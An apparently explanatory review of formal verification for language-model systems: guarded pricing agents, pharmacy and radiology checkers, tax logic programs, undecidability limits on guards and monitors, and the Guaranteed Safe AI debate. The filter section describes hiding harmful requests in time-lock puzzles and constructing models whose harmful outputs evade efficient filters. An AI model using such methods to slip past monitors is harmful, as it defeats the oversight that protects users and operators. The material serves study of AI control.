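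Akarlar specified the guard in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change from one step to the next. A checking program then tried every combination of four price changes and six advertising budgets over 52 weeks. It found 7.6 million distinct states, and none broke the limits on margin, price or advertising. This doesn't strictly prove Akarlar's claim that Chimera can't break those limits whatever the language model proposes. The check covered a model of the guard with 24 possible choices a week, not the program that ran in the tests or a proposed price rise of 37%. The rules are simple enough that other price changes and budgets would probably pass too. Writing and checking the specification took about 40 hours.

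The check doesn't cover profit. The only evidence about profit comes from the simulation, in which each version of the agent ran for one simulated year under each of three prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-4o alone | With the rules | With the rules and the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance profit and trust | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| Favour sales volume | −$0.10 million | $0.66 million | $1.52 million |
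| Favour margins | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The rules helped most under the volume prompt, where GPT-4o alone cut the price to about cost. Even with the rules in place, it kept proposing deep discounts, and the guard kept raising the price to roughly the lowest permitted level. The full system earned $1.52 million under the same rules, so at least $0.86 million of the guarded agent's shortfall came from poor search.

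Each figure comes from a single run in a market whose parameters Akarlar chose. The causal model learned from simulated data, so it probably predicted better than it would in a real market. In all three conditions, the full system's prompt also asked it to balance profit and trust, which may explain part of its resistance to the one-sided prompts.

### Pharmacy instructions in live use

At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians turn prescribers' notes into instructions such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and pharmacists check them. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording. A small language model picks out the dose, frequency and other details, and rules assemble them into an instruction. Safety rules developed with pharmacists stop MEDIC from making a suggestion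 if, for example, the frequency is missing or a detail conflicts with the drug database.

The researchers first tested MEDIC on 1,200 past prescriptions. A model without these rules, trained on 1.5 million past instructions, made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC. But MEDIC made suggestions for only about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those the other model made 0.58 times as many errors. MEDIC's advantage therefore came from abstaining. The two ratios imply that about 60% of the other model's errors were in the roughly 20% of prescriptions that MEDIC skipped. On this test, using MEDIC's rules to decide when to answer and the other model to write the answer would have resulted in about 42% fewer errors than MEDIC made.

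MEDIC then went live and reduced near-misses by 33% (confidence interval 26% to 40%). A near-miss is an error that a pharmacist catches and sends back before it reaches the patient. The figure covers the whole system, including a part that flags discrepancies in what technicians type, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Near-misses would also fall if pharmacists checked less carefully.

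Even so, this is the only result among these trials that was measured in live use. AWS sells ARc commercially, but An and colleagues' figures for it come from tests.

### Checking diagnoses against findings

An X-ray report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the diagnoses in model-written reports follow from the findings. It uses past chest X-rays and seven models that accept both images and text.

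A language model translates the findings into yes-or-no facts and treats anything unmentioned as absent. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules that link findings to diagnoses, and clinicians corrected them. For instance, a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm implies fluid around the lung. To test a diagnosis *d*, the solver Z3 looks for a situation in which

findings and rules and not *d*

all hold. If there is none, the diagnosis follows from the findings. Otherwise, the filter removes it from the report.

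On two datasets with known diagnoses, the filter raised precision for every model, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. It also lowered recall, here the share of true diagnoses included in the report, by 1.0 to 9.2 points. MedGemma-27B gained 17.8 points of precision and lost 3.3 points of recall on one dataset, while Lingshu-7B gained only 0.3 and lost 9.2 on the other. Singh and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because false diagnoses lead to unnecessary procedures, but removing a true diagnosis could leave a disease untreated. Flagging unsupported diagnoses for the radiologist, instead of deleting them, would keep the true ones in the report.

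The solver guarantees that the report is consistent with itself, but the findings may still not match the X-ray. Experts checked 100 of the translations into logic and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

Galitsky (2026), in *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, had a language model write the rules as well, from medical and other text. The resulting logic program labels facts and rules with details such as their source and reliability, and gives main statements more weight than background. On medical questions with planted errors, it scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while an ordinary logic program scored 0.57. But on 1,200 synthetic accounts of symptoms in patients' everyday language, the labelled program scored lower than the ordinary one, at 0.33 against 0.39.

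Galitsky attributes the low scores to vague language and symptoms that patients only imply, so the difficulty is in grounding. The better scores come from an easier test, in which the planted errors were randomly chosen facts that didn't fit the answer. Only 2% of the 1,000 medical items were faulty, so the score depends on about 20 errors.

Galitsky also asked twelve specialists to judge each answer first without the program's report and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83%, but some of the gain may come from judging each answer a second time.

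### Damage reports for insurers and courts

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system built with a German expert witness who assesses damaged medical devices. Confidentiality rules prevent the expert from sending case data to outside servers, so the system uses a small model, fine-tuned on 899 past reports, that runs on a local computer.

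Before the model writes a chapter, symbolic rules check that the required information is present. Afterwards, pattern matching checks dates, numbers and identifiers against the source, and a neural similarity measure compares whole statements with it. In tests with planted errors, the symbolic rules caught every omission in under 20 milliseconds. Pattern matching caught 83% of false dates, numbers and identifiers, and the similarity measure caught 72% of false statements. Checking the statements took 16.6 seconds per chapter. The preprint doesn't report how often the checks flagged correct text.

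Sigloch and Benzmüller then timed the expert on three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Total working time fell by 30%. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long. The researchers didn't test the model without the checks, so the trial can't show whether the checks saved or added time. It also involved only one user, who had helped to design the system.

### Pricing errors and refusals in tax

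A wrong tax return can cost far more than no answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) accounts for this difference in its evaluation. The evaluation used 100 invented household cases and nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity. A model either calculated the tax directly or wrote a Prolog program to calculate it. If the program failed or ran for more than 10 seconds, the system counted as declining to answer.

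Each outcome has a price:

- An answer that is too high costs the amount of the overpayment.
- An answer that is too low costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the true tax. A smaller shortfall costs nothing.
- Declining to answer costs $270, the average amount that Americans spend on filing their taxes.

If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $16,000 costs nothing, and an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600.

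| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-written tax rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-5, hand-written tax rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, hand-written tax rules, two answers must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

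GPT-5 solved fewer cases with Prolog than when it answered directly, but its average cost fell because it declined many cases instead of answering them wrongly. A few large errors can dominate these averages. With hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 solved one more case than GPT-5 but cost almost 16 times as much. The margin of error for GPT-5's direct answers was $288, so its saving from Prolog could be due to chance.

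Prolog does not protect against errors in a weak model's programs. Llama 3.3 solved one case with Prolog, got 43 wrong and declined the rest, at an average cost of about $252,000, compared with about $1,066 when it answered directly.

Requiring two answers to agree reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from nine to six but raised the average cost by $13.50. Five more refusals account for the entire increase, so the reduction in wrong answers apparently saved nothing. The eliminated errors may have been small understatements, which this formula does not penalize, although a tax authority would still want them corrected.

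The lowest cost, $15.78, depended on people translating the nine sections and a set of example cases into Prolog, but it excludes their labour. GPT-5 then had to translate only the facts of each new case, with five similar examples as a guide. The benchmark's correct answers also came from the hand-written Prolog, so the test couldn't detect places where the translators had misread the law. The price assigned to refusals may also be too low, since the average American spends 13 hours on filing as well as money.

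### Financial rules in past cases and in a proposed design

In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) used 87 past enforcement cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. A language model translated the law and the facts of each case into SMT constraints. A solver then looked for the smallest change to the facts that would have made the company compliant. They report that 86.2% of the generated code was correct.

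In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk-based requirement. Below 150%, the law requires several measures, including carrying out an improvement plan, which this insurer had submitted but not carried out. By default, each changed fact adds a penalty of 1, so carrying out the plan has the same penalty as raising the insurer's capital to 200%, where these measures no longer apply. The weights therefore don't favor carrying out the plan, although it is the more realistic remedy. The solver can also choose values for any facts that the case doesn't mention, so it may treat the other required measures as already taken.

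Hsia and colleagues had the system regenerate its constraints until they reproduced the known violation. This check catches rules that are too loose, but not rules so strict that they would also penalize compliant companies, because every case involved a violation.

Reviewers of such translations need to trace each rule to its source. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes eligibility rules from legislation and cites the passage behind each one. An SMT solver then decides individual applications. The citations make the rules easier to check, though the model can cite the correct passage and still translate it incorrectly.

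*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, in which a language model translates a firm's policies into Lean and a trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove that it complies. A policy might limit a trade to 10% of the capital available that day. Rashie promises mathematical certainty within microseconds but reports no experiment. The figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of its permissions language, Cedar.

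Rashie identifies translation as the main weakness and suggests a fixed vocabulary to reduce errors and an isolated environment to limit the damage if the translation is compromised. However, isolation wouldn't stop a wrongly approved trade, because the system sends approved trades to the market.

In the first planned phase, the firm would measure translation errors by having the system assess logged actions, without blocking any, and comparing its decisions with those of compliance staff. Such tests seem uncommon. *NOMOS* (2026) compares systems that turn written policies into guards for tool calls, and reports that none of those in its comparison table replays an agent's behaviour before deployment.

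## What no checker can guarantee

Careful translation and testing can remove many of the errors described so far. But some limits would remain even if every rule were written perfectly, because for certain rules no program can determine in every case whether an output breaks them.

A policy is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly determines whether any given output is forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that if a generator can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. They also prove that if the policy is undecidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

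### The proof for guards

In the proof, a generator is a program that takes a prompt and a seed, which fixes its random choices, and always returns a string. If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as an exact guard.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. The following procedure then decides the policy for any string *w*:

1. List all pairs of prompt and seed in a fixed order, and run the generator on each until it produces *w*. The search always ends, because the generator can produce every string.
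2. Give the guard that prompt together with *w*. (The guard needs a prompt because its verdict may depend on one.)
3. If the guard blocks *w*, then *w* is forbidden. If not, *w* is permitted.

So an exact guard can exist only for a decidable policy.

Suppose the policy is undecidable and a sound guard blocks only finitely many permitted outputs. A program could contain a list of those outputs, follow the three steps and correct the verdict for anything on the list. This program would decide the policy, which is impossible. The contradiction requires only that such a program exists, even if nobody knows what is on the list. A sound guard for an undecidable policy therefore blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. By the same reasoning, a permissive guard for such a policy passes infinitely many forbidden outputs.

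### Banned phrases and running programs

A list of banned phrases is decidable, because a program can scan the text once and find any phrase on the list. A rule about what a program does when it runs is different. Suppose an airline forbids its chatbot to write any program that would ever delete a booking. Take any program P, and let `simulate` run it without carrying out its actions:

```
simulate(P)
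delete_all_bookings()
```

These two lines delete the bookings if P finishes and do nothing if P runs forever. An exact guard could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Amer and colleagues extend this result to every rule that judges programs only by their actions, unless the rule forbids all programs or none.

A guard that simulates a program will eventually find a deletion if there is one, but if it has found none after an hour, it can't rule out a later one.

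A narrower rule can avoid the problem. Whether a program deletes a booking within its first million steps is decidable, because the guard can simulate that many steps. Another option is proof-carrying code, though a guard that requires a proof also blocks harmless programs that lack one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related limit, that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity, where complexity measures how much information a case contains. It recommends verifying individual cases instead of characterizing all compliant behaviour.

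### Why actions are easier to police

A monitor observes a program's actions as it runs and can stop the program before its next action. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor for a rule exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions breaks that rule.

For the two-line program above, a monitor lets the simulation run and stops the program if it attempts the deletion, so it doesn't need to predict whether P will finish. Checking whether a program's next action is a deletion is easy, even though determining whether it will ever delete a booking is hard.

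This advantage disappears if the forbidden action is delivering a message whose content breaks an undecidable rule. For instance, before an agent emails someone a program, the monitor would have to determine what that program will do. But if the recipient's computer has its own monitor, that monitor can still block the deletion.

| Rule | When the check happens | Can enforcement be exact? |
|---|---|---|
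| The text contains no banned phrase | Before delivery | Yes |
| No false statements about whole numbers, using addition only | Before delivery | Yes |
| The same, with addition and multiplication | Before delivery | No |
| No program that would ever delete a booking | Before the program runs | No |
| No program that deletes a booking within a million steps | Before the program runs | Yes |
| No deletion of a booking | As the program attempts each action | Yes |
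| No emailing of a program that would ever delete a booking | Before the email goes out | No |

This helps to explain why guards on tool calls can offer stronger guarantees than guards on prose. But the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop it. Stopping must also be safe, so shields for vehicles look ahead.

The theorems also assume that someone has defined the policy precisely. Many of the agent rules that were hard to enforce, such as those about tone or common sense, lack a precise definition.

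### What the theorems leave open

Every real chatbot has a length limit, so it can't produce every string, and the theorem for guards doesn't strictly apply to it. With finitely many possible outputs, an exact guard exists in principle as a table of verdicts. But for replies of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that table would need roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct the right guard for every length limit. A particular system with a length limit might still have an exact guard that takes little compute to run.

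The theorems also don't set a minimum for the average error. A guard may make infinitely many mistakes, all on strings that almost never occur. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set accounts for more than, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard always exists, but the proof gives no general way to build one.

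A low average error offers little comfort against attackers, who look for the rare failures. If one use in 1,000 is hostile, one hostile use in 100 gets a forbidden output past the guard, and each such output causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss per use is at least

0.001 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,

however well the guard handles ordinary users.

If a policy is undecidable, every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output, so randomness doesn't help. If a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no single algorithm can determine, for every guard, whether it is sound by inspecting its code. This holds even for a simple policy on phrases. Engineers can still prove that a particular guard is sound, especially if they designed it with that proof in mind.

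### Filters that would take too long

A rule may be decidable but take too long to check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that an efficient filter may not exist even where a slower one could work. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. In one proposed design, solving the puzzle requires squaring a number repeatedly, and each step depends on the previous one, so extra computers don't help.

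An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that seems ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. Giving the filter as much computing power as the model would remove this obstacle, but the operator would then have to trust a second powerful system.

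The result for outputs is stronger in one respect, because it covers filters that run longer than the model, though not long enough to break the cryptography it relies on. Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. They assume that neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard that defines harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this assumption is necessary because, if the filter could compute the standard, the standard could itself be used as a filter.

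The theorem about outputs therefore doesn't cover easily checked rules, such as a refund deadline, and a guard on the tool call can still enforce them.

Ball and colleagues prove only that some models defeat every efficient filter, but they conclude more broadly that filters outside a model can't make it safe. They acknowledge that the models they construct are contrived, and reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a flaw that had seemed only theoretical let attackers steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but it doesn't show that existing models hide requests in this way.

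### From the proof to the world

Even a perfect check of a formal rule doesn't show that the rule expresses what people wanted. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. A mistake can arise between any two neighbouring levels, as when a program's specification is too weak.

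*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with 105 million runs on generated inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part with no specification, and the other was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

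The checker can be faulty too. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in Lean that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. The bug doesn't invalidate genuine proofs, but it shows why a second, independent checker is useful. Wayne, in the newsletter *Computer Things*, considers bugs in provers much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong.

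Restricting the rule to actions makes it enforceable but leaves out much of what people care about. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a guarantee at the boundary where an AI system's actions take effect. The guarantee excludes truthfulness and non-manipulation by design, because they depend on what the output means. Like some software proofs, it covers a formal model instead of the running code, and a safety condition that is trivially true can leave the intended behaviour unmonitored.

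Harm to other systems is particularly hard to specify. A commenter on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server elsewhere on the internet. Each request is harmless on its own, but together they trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the flaws of every system the program might reach.

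Blocking more outputs isn't necessarily safer. Amer and colleagues point out that a strict guard may withhold a warning, a remedy or an argument that would have exposed a flaw in the policy. They don't claim to have found such a case, but a guard's compliance record could not reveal one.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

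In a power grid, for instance, the world model would describe how electricity flows, the specification would limit the load on each line, and the verifier would check each plan before the grid operator used it. The check would not require anyone to understand how the AI produces the plans.

They argue that testing can't provide comparable assurance. Specialists examined one of ChatGPT's models for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Engineering theory has made other technologies much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while fewer than 0.4% of modern bridges fail per decade.

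The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the system will be safe in reality. With ε at one in a million, a plan of 1,000 steps is safe with at least 99.9% probability. With ε at one in a thousand, the figure falls to 37%, although the proof is equally valid.

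Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a formal definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because such an AI might succeed by trial and correction, or with an internal model that nobody can inspect, whereas a verifier needs an explicit one. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

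### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. Engineers verified that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software faults account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

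Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

Some of this criticism misreads the proposal. Dickson takes it to promise a failure rate of zero, but its definition also allows a limit on the probability of failure. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, says in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that nobody meant to compute which DNA is safe. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a synthesis machine would refuse all others. Checking whether a sequence is on a list is decidable,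 and a monitor can block synthesis, but the board would have to make the scientific judgement about which sequences to permit.

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro similarly responds to the undecidability results by arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their systems to be verifiable. This argument fits the theorems, which allow exact guards for restricted classes of programs, but it doesn't help with parts of the world that engineers didn't design.

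For those, Ammann, another co-author, relies on overapproximation. A model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen if it reliably includes everything that could happen. To rule out infection by a new virus, one might check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating the whole body. The test errs on the side of caution and would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

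Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, which the monitor tests. Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware". It was fair to demand a demonstration, though another commenter noted that the proposal was less than a year old.

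Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less about where the approach applies. Ammann considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and better suited to power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use such well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

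*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on formal verification but concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

The largest practical test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple initially led. The agency cancelled a planned phase to develop specialized AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

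*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for modelling and proof. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, which check its outputs before they take effect. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Ammann now considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

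Critics had the fewest doubts that verification could work for software. Hatfield-Dodds had already agreed that better software security would be valuable, but denied that it was an AI safety agenda. Others answered that security matters for safety because attackers could steal a powerful model and misuse it.

Progress in AI has settled only part of the argument. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not soon with models of the physical world. Proofs have since become far easier to produce, as the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Ammann's plan lists as an open question how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity. It also notes that as proofs multiply, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions that people must check.

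Learning the world model from data might reduce the work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models whose simplifications have a measurable error that a verifier can take into account. But *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works published in October 2026, warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. Errors can also enter through sensors, memory, planning or later updates.

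Dickson also raised the problem of how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine actually delivered, with no hidden defects or backdoors. In 2025 Ammann suggested cryptographic certificates backed by tamper-resistant hardware. The 2026 plan still lists this problem as needing further work.
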